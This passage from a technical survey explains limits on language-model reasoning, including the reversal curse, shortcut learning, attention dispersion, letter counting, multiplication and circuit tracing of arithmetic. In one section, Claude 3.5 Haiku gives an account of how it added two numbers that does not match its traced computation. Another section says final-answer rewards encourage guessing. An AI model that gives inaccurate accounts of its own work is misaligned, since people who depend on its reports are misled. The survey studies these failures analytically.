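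The researchers traced the difference to where the networks stored the facts. In composition questions, the lower layers looked up Ann's mother and the upper layers then looked up Beth's employer, so the upper layers needed their own copy of the employer fact. Training created that copy only for facts that had served as the second step of some question, because nothing rewarded a second copy of a fact that always appeared alone. In comparison questions, the lower layers looked up both ages at once and the upper layers only had to compare them, so one copy of each age was enough.

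To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues made the layers share weights, so that a fact stored in one layer was available in others. The model then got better at composing facts that had only appeared alone. This is stronger evidence than the tracing alone because the experiment changed the suspected cause and produced the expected result.

A model that writes out its steps can avoid this problem, because once it has written "Beth", it can look up her employer in the lower layers on its next pass. The training data of large models also contains many facts in both roles, but these models are still less reliable at two-step recall than at recalling single facts.

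### Facts that work in only one direction

A model may be able to use a fact to answer some questions but not others. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that give B and ask for A. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time when given the parent.

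Real celebrities are a poor test because web pages mention Tom Cruise far more often than his mother, so the researchers invented people. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how GPT-4 generated names and descriptions, which the researchers paired at random. One set of training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another set, about different people, put the description first.

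After further training on these sentences, GPT-3 gave the right name for a description about 97% of the time if the description had come first in training. Given those people's names, it produced the right description almost 0% of the time. It did equally badly at naming people from their descriptions when the names had come first in training, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

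The training objective explains much of this. For a sentence with name *N* followed by description *D*, the quantity that training reduces is

$$-\log p(N) - \log p(D \mid N)$$

Training makes the description D more probable after the name N. The reverse question depends on p(N | D), which does not appear in the formula. By Bayes' rule, the other probabilities determine p(N | D), so a perfectly consistent model would get p(N | D) right. But a network computes each probability separately from the preceding text, and this training does not force the results to agree. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the problem partly to the training objective.

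Models can usually answer in either direction when the sentence stating the fact is in the prompt, because attention can retrieve the name from beside the description. They have difficulty when they must recall the fact from their weights. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* found that models could also answer reversed questions in multiple-choice form, where the question contains both the name and the description, but only for facts they had learned with the name first. The model therefore stores something it can use to check an answer, even when it can't produce that answer from a description.

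Training on text in both directions largely removes the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once in normal order and once in reverse, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of compute. The researchers argue that more ordinary text would not be enough, because most facts are rare and many may appear in only one direction even in trillions of words.

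### Chains of thought outside the training range

Written steps help a model only if it can produce the right steps for the new problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tested this with transformers trained from scratch on short strings of letters. They learned to apply rules, such as moving each letter along the alphabet or rotating the order of the letters, and to write the result of each step. The test problems then differed from the training problems in the combination of rules, the length of the problem or the format of the prompt.

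Accuracy was nearly perfect on problems like those in training but collapsed when the problems differed more. When a problem required a combination of rules missing from training, the models often wrote fluent steps for a combination they had seen instead. A little further training on the new kind of problem quickly raised accuracy. The study concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

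This claim fits the evidence from these models, but its wording is too broad for language models in general. If every training string has four letters, "always write four letters" fits the data as well as the intended rule, and nothing in the training of a tiny network that has seen only those strings favors the intended rule. The experiment shows that training on correct written steps doesn't guarantee that a model learns a general method.

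Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, measured the effect of length more finely. They trained six-layer transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. In this example, double(2) gives 4, squaring it gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The training solutions had up to 595 tokens. Accuracy was 99.6% on the longer solutions within that limit, 79.0% on solutions up to a quarter over it, and 24.5% on those between a quarter and a half over it, compared with about 10% for guessing.

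They compared this ordinary chain of thought with a *recursive* model, which has the same architecture but opens a fresh context for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. On solutions a quarter to a half longer than the limit, the recursive model scored 99.3%. The ordinary model's difficulty therefore depended on having the whole solution in context, not on the arithmetic.

### Planting a shortcut and breaking it

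Longer solutions differ from shorter ones in many ways, so the ordinary model's failure on them doesn't show which rule it had learned. Yang and colleagues therefore planted a known shortcut in other experiments. During training, some incidental feature of the written solution always matched the right answer. In one case, a value from a deep step equaled the final answer, so the model could copy it instead of finishing the calculation. For the test, they kept the format of the problems but broke the match.

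| Planted feature | Ordinary model, match intact | Ordinary model, match broken | Answers following the shortcut, match broken | Recursive model, match broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from a deep step | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Hidden intermediate number | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Combination of distant results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Combination of results near the answer | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
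| Combination weighted by position | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

Most of the ordinary model's answers were exactly the ones the shortcut predicts. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than low accuracy alone, which could also result from harder problems or random errors.

Yang and colleagues explain the choice of rule with an idealised learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its training data:

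$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\,:\, f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for all}\ x \in X} |f|$$

Here *X* is the set of training inputs, *f*\* is the intended rule and |*f*| is the length of the shortest description of a rule *f*. Suppose the intended rule accepts any block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If no training string is longer than four symbols, the only training strings it can accept are 01 and 0011. A rule that lists those two may have a shorter description than one that compares block lengths, in which case the learner would choose the list and reject 000111.

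A preference for short rules works well on new data of the same kind as the training data. With enough examples, the ordinary model matched the recursive one on such data, so a standard test would not have revealed a problem. This preference becomes harmful when an incidental feature permits an even shorter rule. Yang and colleagues consider a rule that reads the whole solution and is shorter than any rule that fits the training data by reading only the current subproblem. They prove that such a rule must fail on some subproblem from training when that subproblem appears alone. Bhatia's puzzle solver failed in much the same way on puzzles that consisted only of the final move.

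The recursive model avoids these shortcuts because it doesn't receive the irrelevant context they depend on. Hiding that context requires someone to know in advance what is irrelevant, which is easy for nested arithmetic and much harder for an ordinary question. It also doesn't guarantee success on new kinds of subproblem. When solutions were more than five times longer than the training limit, some of the subproblems were longer too, and the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4%.

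### How far the results carry over to large models

The controlled experiments show that a transformer can be nearly perfect on familiar data and still have learned the wrong rule. This should apply to large models too, since they have a similar architecture and much of their training is also next-word prediction. However, the accuracy figures from small models are little help in estimating how often it happens in large ones.

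Broad data removes many shortcuts. In the experiments that planted an incidental feature, the feature matched the answer in every training example. If it had failed in some of them, a model relying on it would have needed extra rules for the exceptions, and the intended rule might have become the shortest one that fit. Training on many kinds of arithmetic and puzzles also makes a model less dependent on any one format. But some gaps in broad data still hurt performance. CLIP did far worse on drawings when researchers removed drawings from its training data.

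In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model writes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely, so the model isn't limited to imitating solutions that someone else wrote. It can also practise noticing and correcting mistakes. This may be why o1-preview almost closed the gap between common and rare tasks. However, if the reward depends only on the final answer, a shortcut that gives right answers on the practice problems earns the same reward as the intended method.

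Some errors by large models also don't seem to come from gaps in training data. More reasoning effort alone sharply raised Gemini 4 Carbon's mathematics score in the 2026 exam. A shortage of relevant examples might have made the model less reliable at low effort, but it can't have left it without the ability.

Similar failures can also have different causes. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking and three other models on the 8-puzzle, a smaller version of the 15 puzzle, without letting them run code. The models often attempted invalid moves, as Bhatia's model did, but they did so on random boards, which Bhatia's model solved almost perfectly after training on a million of them. The general models had far broader training but probably much less practice at this task, and their errors may have come from losing track of the board over many moves.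 To show that missing data causes a failure in a large model, researchers would need to train comparable large models with and without the relevant examples, including during reinforcement learning.

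## Limits set by architecture and training

A model can fail at a task even when its training data contains many relevant examples. There may be no setting of the network's weights that solves the task, training may fail to find a solution that exists, or training may find a solution that works only on inputs like those in the training data. Each of these explanations needs different evidence, although people often describe all three by saying that transformers "can't" do something.

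Only a mathematical argument can establish that no setting of a network's weights can solve a task. If one network fails and another of the same design succeeds after different training, the first failed to learn a solution that its design allows. A network that does well on inputs up to the length it trained on, but badly on longer ones, has learned a solution that doesn't extend to them.

### How an easy feature crowds out a better one

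Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones (*simplicity bias*). When a simple but unreliable pattern already fits the training examples, further training does little to make the network learn a more reliable one.

An invented classifier shows how this happens. It separates cows (label *y* = +1) from camels (*y* = −1) using two features. The background, x₁, is easy to detect and equals 3*y* in every training picture. The animal's shape, x₂, is reliable but fainter, and equals *y*. The classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. Its *margin* m is this output multiplied by *y*, so a large positive margin means a confident right answer. Training reduces the usual loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), by changing the weights in small steps proportional to

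$$\Delta w_1 \propto \frac{3}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \Delta w_2 \propto \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Both steps shrink as the classifier becomes confident. The factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) is 0.5 at the start and 0.007 when the margin reaches 5. The background's weight grows three times as fast as the shape's, so the background supplies 90% of the margin. At a margin of 5, the shape's weight is 0.5, but it would have reached about 2.6 if the classifier had trained on shape alone for the same time. For a cow on sand, the background counts toward "camel" and the margin is −4, so the classifier confidently mislabels the cow as a camel.

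This loss of learning signal is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not change this result.

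The paper also proves that strengthening one feature can weaken the network's final response to another. The proof assumes two classes, two interacting features of unequal strength, and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly during training. As a remedy, the paper replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming ever more confident based on one feature. The network then learned the curved boundary again, so it had been able to represent the better solution all along.

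Exceptions in the training data, such as pictures of cows on sand, reduce starvation because their margin is negative, so they keep pushing the classifier towards shape. Rare exceptions contribute little to the total, however. Language models train with the same kind of loss, so starvation could affect them too, but these experiments don't measure how much.

### Attention that blurs on long inputs

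An attention head gives each token a score and then uses the *softmax* function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose one relevant token scores δ higher than the other n − 1 tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1}$$

If δ stays the same, the weight falls as the input grows, because every extra token takes a small share. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each head of Gemma 2B, a small open model, as it read about 4,000 tokens of code. The average difference was 5.7 and the largest was 14.8. Using these values for δ gives the following weights:

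| Number of tokens | Weight on the relevant token, δ = 5.7 | Weight on the relevant token, δ = 14.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 7% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 73% |

A single attention head trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 focused sharply on the right item in sets of that size, but its weights spread out as the number of items kept doubling. A proof shows that this must eventually happen in every head that attends to the whole input, because a transformer with a finite vocabulary can produce only a limited range of attention scores.

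The length a head can handle grows exponentially with δ, so the proof does not give a practical length limit. An average head in the table blurs within a thousand tokens, while the sharpest still works at a million. Real heads would do somewhat worse, because the other tokens don't all get the lowest score. To keep the weight constant, δ must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Veličković and colleagues suggest adjusting the softmax after training to sharpen the weights. Making it pick only the top-scoring token can make results worse, because on larger inputs the wrong token may have the top score.

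Attention can also become too sharp. According to *SSA* (2025), a large number in the input can draw nearly all of a head's attention to one token, even if that token is irrelevant.

### Different inputs with nearly the same final state

An attention head that averages over its input has trouble counting identical tokens, because the average of fifty is the same as the average of fifty-one. If a head gives equal weight to 300 ones followed by a zero, the zero gets only a third of one percent of the total weight. Many models store their numbers with two or three significant digits, so rounding can erase a difference that small.

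Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved a version of this for whole transformers. They compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. If information about position fades with distance, the final hidden states of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. Once rounding makes the states identical, the model must give both sequences the same answer. In Gemma 7B, the states for strings of repeated digits were nearly indistinguishable at a length of about 50.

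Gemini 1.5 made errors that fit this account. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero was at the start of the row, perhaps because information from early tokens can reach the final state by more routes. When it had to count long rows of ones, its most common answer was 100, which suggests that it was estimating. Errors still grew with length when it was prompted to work step by step.

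The researchers measured hidden states only in Gemma, so collapse remains a hypothesis for Gemini. Gemini did better when given the hint that the last digit is "not necessarily a 1". But the hint nearly reveals the answer, so the improvement doesn't show that Gemini read the row any better. Ordinary text seldom repeats one token many times. For repeated digits, adding a comma after every third one kept Gemma's final states well apart.

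### Letters hidden inside tokens

If a model's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model receives one code for each piece and no direct information about its letters. This is a common explanation for why language models miscount the Rs in the word.

Tokens make the task indirect, but they don't make it impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens:

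$$\#_R(\text{strawberry}) = \#_R(\text{straw}) + \#_R(\text{berry}) = 1 + 2 = 3$$

Because the vocabulary is finite, a network could store the letter counts of every token and add them up, but it has to learn those counts from indirect evidence. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) traces this knowledge to the way tokenisers merge letters, to spelling rules, and to links between parts of words and their meaning or grammar.

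*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven older models that were not trained for long reasoning. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time but gave the position of its last occurrence correctly only 32% of the time. Counting accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05) and more strongly correlated with the true count (−0.31) and word length (−0.21). Position accuracy was lower when the letter was inside a longer token. Tokens thus seem to obscure where letters are more than how many there are. All seven models used tokens, though, so the study can't show how a model that reads single letters would have done.

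Some models also encode the correct letter count internally but answer incorrectly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked open models with up to 9 billion parameters to count letters in words without writing intermediate steps. The correct answers were 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than chance. But linear probes at the word's last token could recover the correct count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, including for words the probes had not been trained on.

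In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answered "1", the probes did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The last layers then made "1" more probable. Datta and colleagues conclude that those layers suppress the right answer, but the layers may just default to "1" when the signal for the count is too weak. Switching off the components that make "1" more probable would help distinguish these explanations, because accuracy should rise if they suppress a usable answer.

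A reasoning model can get around the problem by writing out the word, which gives it a separate token for each letter. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to reply with only a number. In ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. In a chain of thought reproduced in *The First Impression Problem* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 spelled out "strawberry" and correctly placed the Rs third, eighth and ninth. But R1 then wrote that it thought the word had two Rs, and went back to check the spelling.

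By November 2025, the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that they could still give wrong answers about misspelled and invented words, and presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. The paper's examples were selected from a few attempts, so they don't show how often the models fail.

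### A fixed number of layers

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it writes the next token. According to a theorem by Li and colleagues, summarised in Zhang's *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. If it first writes *T* intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* logic gates can solve. The theorem shows that weights capable of this exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

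Zhang nevertheless argues that the architecture makes exact arithmetic impossible and that written steps only work around this. As evidence, the paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o correctly explained how to compare decimals but answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. This shows that a model can describe a method without reliably applying it, but not that the architecture prevents it from applying the method. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so a fixed number of layers doesn't rule it out, and small transformers have learned to multiply without written steps.

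### Why ordinary training failed at multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied the multiplication of two four-digit numbers. To calculate digit *k* of the answer, counting from the right and starting at 0, add the products of digits that belong in that column to the carry from the previous column:

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

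Here a and b are the digits of the two numbers, c is the answer digit and r is the carry. For 23 × 45, the first column gives 3 × 5 = 15, so c is 5 and r is 1. The second gives 2 × 5 + 3 × 4 + 1 = 23, so c is 3 and r is 2. The third gives 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, and the answer is 1,035. With four-digit numbers, a middle column can combine four products with a carry that depends on all the columns before it.

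A two-layer transformer trained from scratch on 80,800 problems got about 81% of the individual digits right but less than 1% of the complete answers. It soon learned the two lowest-order digits and the highest-order one, and later the third lowest, but never the four in between. A twelve-layer network failed in the same way.

They also trained a network of the same two-layer design on examples with the steps written out. At each stage of training they removed eight more tokens of the steps, until only the question and answer remained. With this method, called *implicit chain of thought*, the model became 100% accurate without writing any steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a related method works for parity, the task of telling whether a group of bits contains an odd number of ones. Each stage trains one level of the calculation, so the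 network doesn't have to learn every level at once.

In the successful multiplication model, each first-layer head attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product in the hidden state of an earlier token. When the model produced an answer digit, the second-layer heads retrieved the products needed to compute it. Probes could read the column total ĉₖ much more accurately from this model than from the failed one. In the failed model, the middle digits of the answer did not respond properly to changes in some of the digits they depend on.

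Bai and colleagues then returned to ordinary training and added one signal. While the model predicted each answer digit, two second-layer heads also had to produce outputs from which a simple linear formula could calculate ĉₖ. The errors of that formula counted towards the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{column total}}$$

With this signal, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. The architecture had therefore been capable of multiplication from the start, and ordinary training had failed to find a solution. (A news summary, University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, blames the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results. The experiment contradicts this.)

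Ordinary training sometimes works, however. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on a million problems without written steps or an extra signal. Accuracy was 78% to 89% in three runs with a space between digits, but 1% when the digits were run together.

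They suggest that the space gives the network a place to prepare the next digit without also having to represent the previous digit. Activation patching supports part of this. When they replaced the hidden state at one of these spaces with the hidden state from a problem with a different carry, the next digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases. But the extra tokens also allow more computation, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. It tested the format without spaces only once.

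In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the long-range dependencies between digits in multiplication come from writing numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer. Wei placed the products of binary digits in a grid, so that each step involved only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned this step from numbers of up to six bits and, by repeating it, correctly multiplied 4,096-bit numbers.

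Transformers given the same grid also learned the single step perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat it on larger numbers. The grid provides part of the method by putting every product of two digits in a useful place. The experiment shows that multiplication is simple in the right layout, but a general model has to find such a layout itself.

### What written steps and tools can fix

Satariyan and colleagues' transformer reached 100% accuracy when they let it write out its intermediate steps, but each step must still be small enough for one pass through the network. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows a small model's attempt at 983 × 43. The model got all six partial products right: 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. It then had to add them in a single step and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. Adding them one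 at a time would have split this step into smaller ones.

Tools can take over more of the work. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba, a network that reads text through a fixed-size memory instead of attention, to multiply with a tool. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, it could multiply numbers of up to 1,000 digits. But as Barbero and colleagues point out, a model often has to copy part of its input into a tool, so a copying error can still make the result wrong.

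### Rewarding only the final answer

In reinforcement learning, developers often reward a model for a correct final answer, regardless of how it reached that answer. This can encourage guessing. If a correct answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models are scored this way, which favours models that guess when unsure.

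Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that such rewards also favour shortcuts. They assume that the shortcut predicts the reward so well on the training problems that the proper reasoning adds nothing, and that the shortcut is easier to learn. Under these assumptions, training on more problems of the same kind won't remove the shortcut. Rewarding each correct step would help if the shortcut can't produce correct steps.

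The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the argument depends on whether real training meets them. Training is less likely to meet them when its problems are varied.

A test of the argument compared models rewarded for final answers with models rewarded for each step. Both kinds of model attempted 472 mathematics problems in their usual form and again with an altered rule, such as doing addition before multiplication.

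| Model | Final-answer reward, usual rules | Final-answer reward, altered rule | Step reward, usual rules | Step reward, altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.0% | 38.1% | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.2% | 43.6% | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Models rewarded for each step and models rewarded only for final answers had similar accuracy under the usual rules, but those rewarded for each step did much better when the rules were altered. Some models rewarded only for final answers restated the new rule and then calculated with the old one.

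The comparison is good evidence that step rewards helped these models, but weaker evidence that final-answer rewards caused the problem. The models had learned the usual order of operations long before this training, so the weakness may already have been there. Chen and colleagues report no scores from before the training to check this. They also give few details of the practice problems and the step rewards. If the rewards penalised steps that broke a stated rule, they directly taught the skill that the test measures.

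## Heuristics and competing pathways traced inside trained models

A network trained on right answers can learn any method that produces enough of them. To find out which method a trained model uses, researchers have to trace a particular computation through its layers. So far they have mostly traced small computations, such as adding two numbers or answering a question that requires connecting two facts. Even in these, they found several partial methods running in parallel, and some of the models' mistakes seem to depend on how those methods combine.

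### Subtraction by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four open language models answer bare problems such as "226 − 68 =" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They focused on Llama 3 8B, which represents any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. The prompt is therefore four tokens long, and the model must produce 158 as the next token, without written steps.

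The researchers used activation patching to find the parts involved, replacing the output of an attention head or MLP sublayer with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. A component mattered if the swap made the original answer, 158, less probable or the other problem's answer, 38, more probable. Only a few attention heads mattered. Three of them copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the "=" token, where the MLPs in the second half of the network compute the answer. When the researchers set everything outside this circuit to its average output, the model kept about 96% of its performance on problems it had solved.

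An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons. Ignoring rescaling and the rest of the network, the score of a possible answer *r* is

$$\text{score}(r) \approx \sum_n a_n\,(v_n \cdot u_r)$$

Here aₙ is how strongly neuron *n* fires, vₙ is the fixed list of numbers it adds to the hidden state when it fires, and uᵣ is the list the model's last step uses to score the token *r*.

About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for high performance on arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues plotted which pairs of numbers up to 300 make each neuron fire. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the model's scores for numbers in that range. This requires only a rough difference between the two inputs, not the exact answer. Other neurons fire when the answer has a certain last digit, when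 one of the inputs falls in a certain range, or when the two inputs are equal.

In an invented example, three such rules each add one point to every answer they allow for 226 − 68:

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Last digit is 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

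The rules identify 158 only when combined. A real problem involves many more neurons, with unequal weights. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a *bag of heuristics*.

They matched neurons to rules automatically. For a rule that covers 1,000 problems, they took the 1,000 problems on which a neuron was most active and counted a match if the rule covered at least 60% of them. They found that 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule. The test is strict for narrow rules but loose for broad ones. The rule "the first number is even" covers about half of all problems, so it would cover about 50% of the top problems for a neuron that fired at random.

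The ablations are better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems generally fell less. The model still solved most of the covered problems, as expected if each answer depends on several rules. In a second test, they switched off neurons chosen separately for each problem, using only the rules that should apply to it. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply.

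They repeated the second test at different stages of training for Pythia 6.9B, a weaker model. At every stage, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero on problems the model had solved. The rules therefore don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

The account explains errors less convincingly. Llama 3 8B solves 84% of multiplications and 92% to 97% of problems with the other operations. To test whether it fails when too few rules cover a problem, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it solved with 50 it missed. The missed problems had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less in total. Some neurons don't fire when their rule applies, and others add little to the right answer's score. However, the model chooses the answer with the highest score, so a full explanation would also have to measure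 the support for the wrong answer.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper's attribution graph for 36 + 59 contains two main routes. In the approximate route, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the exact route, which covers only the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two routes favour 95.

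The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a list of references, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which means adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to add and hasn't just memorised how to complete one format of arithmetic problem.

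Combining the two routes is a sound method, within limits. Let *s* be the true sum and ŝ the rough estimate. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so choosing the number closest to the estimate that has the correct last digit gives the right answer whenever

$$|\hat s - s| < 5$$

If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the nearest candidates are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. An estimate of 89 would have given 85, which has the right last digit but is ten too small.

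Estimating the sum of two two-digit numbers to within 5 is fairly easy. For seven-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be accurate to roughly one part in a million, or the network would have to work out more digits exactly. Column addition avoids this problem because it repeats the same small step for each digit and carries the result.

Haiku's method is a heuristic that works up to a certain size of number. It is not a shortcut that depends on an incidental regularity in the training data, because a sum that is near 92 and ends in 5 is 95 in any text. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics they found in Llama 3 8B with a genuine algorithm, but their findings overlap a good deal with those for Haiku. Both models contain components for ranges and for last digits, and Llama 3 8B gets 97% of its additions right. Whether such a set of rules counts as an algorithm depends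 more on how it handles larger numbers than on its parts. Tokenisation may matter too, since Llama 3's tokens can contain several digits, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that reads one digit at a time might calculate differently.

When asked how it had got 95, Claude described a different method. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which is a separate process from learning to add.

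*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of explanation as incomplete rather than false, because it leaves out the lookup of approximate sums. That seems generous, since the model described a carrying step and the published account of the graph has none, although such graphs capture only part of a computation. The model also gave its explanation after the answer, so this example is weak evidence about steps a model writes before answering.

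### Recalling two facts in a row

The two routes a model uses to add numbers can run at the same time. A question such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is harder to split into parallel steps, because the model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song before it can look up his wife, Yoko Ono. Researchers call the intermediate answer, here Lennon, the *bridge entity*.

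Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, generated 82,020 questions of this kind from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six open models that had to answer immediately. For each model, they removed questions it could still answer when either the song or the word "performer" was left out. They then compared the questions the model answered correctly with those it missed despite knowing both facts when asked about them separately.

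They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model continue writing. That prompt lists names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, which the copied state replaces. If the model goes on to describe John Lennon, the state contained information about him.

The bridge entity typically appeared in early layers, at the last token of "Imagine", and the final answer appeared later, at the last token of the question. On questions that Llama 3 8B got right, the bridge entity appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5, out of 32. This suggests that the model can fail when it identifies Lennon too late, because the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife, even if earlier layers do. The small networks that learned two-step tasks from scratch had a similar problem when their upper layers lacked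 a copy of the second fact.

The timings alone are mixed evidence for this. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on missed questions than on correct ones. The delay was three layers in Llama 3 8B but only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier on missed questions.

Biran and colleagues therefore tested the idea with *back-patching*. They ran the model on a question and saved the hidden state of one token at a late layer. They then ran the same question again, inserted the saved state at an earlier layer and let the model finish. The information in that state thus went through the intervening layers a second time. The table gives the share of missed questions for which this produced the right answer:

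| Model | State inserted at the end of the first description ("Imagine") | State inserted at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These figures are upper limits. A question counted as repaired if any combination of late and early layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations, so some changes might produce the right answer by luck. A useful control would be to insert unrelated states equally often and count the questions repaired. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions, and that a written chain of thought would be far more effective.

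But the saved states came from the model's own run on the same question, so they added no outside information. When the repair worked, the network already contained what it needed but had not used it successfully on the first pass.

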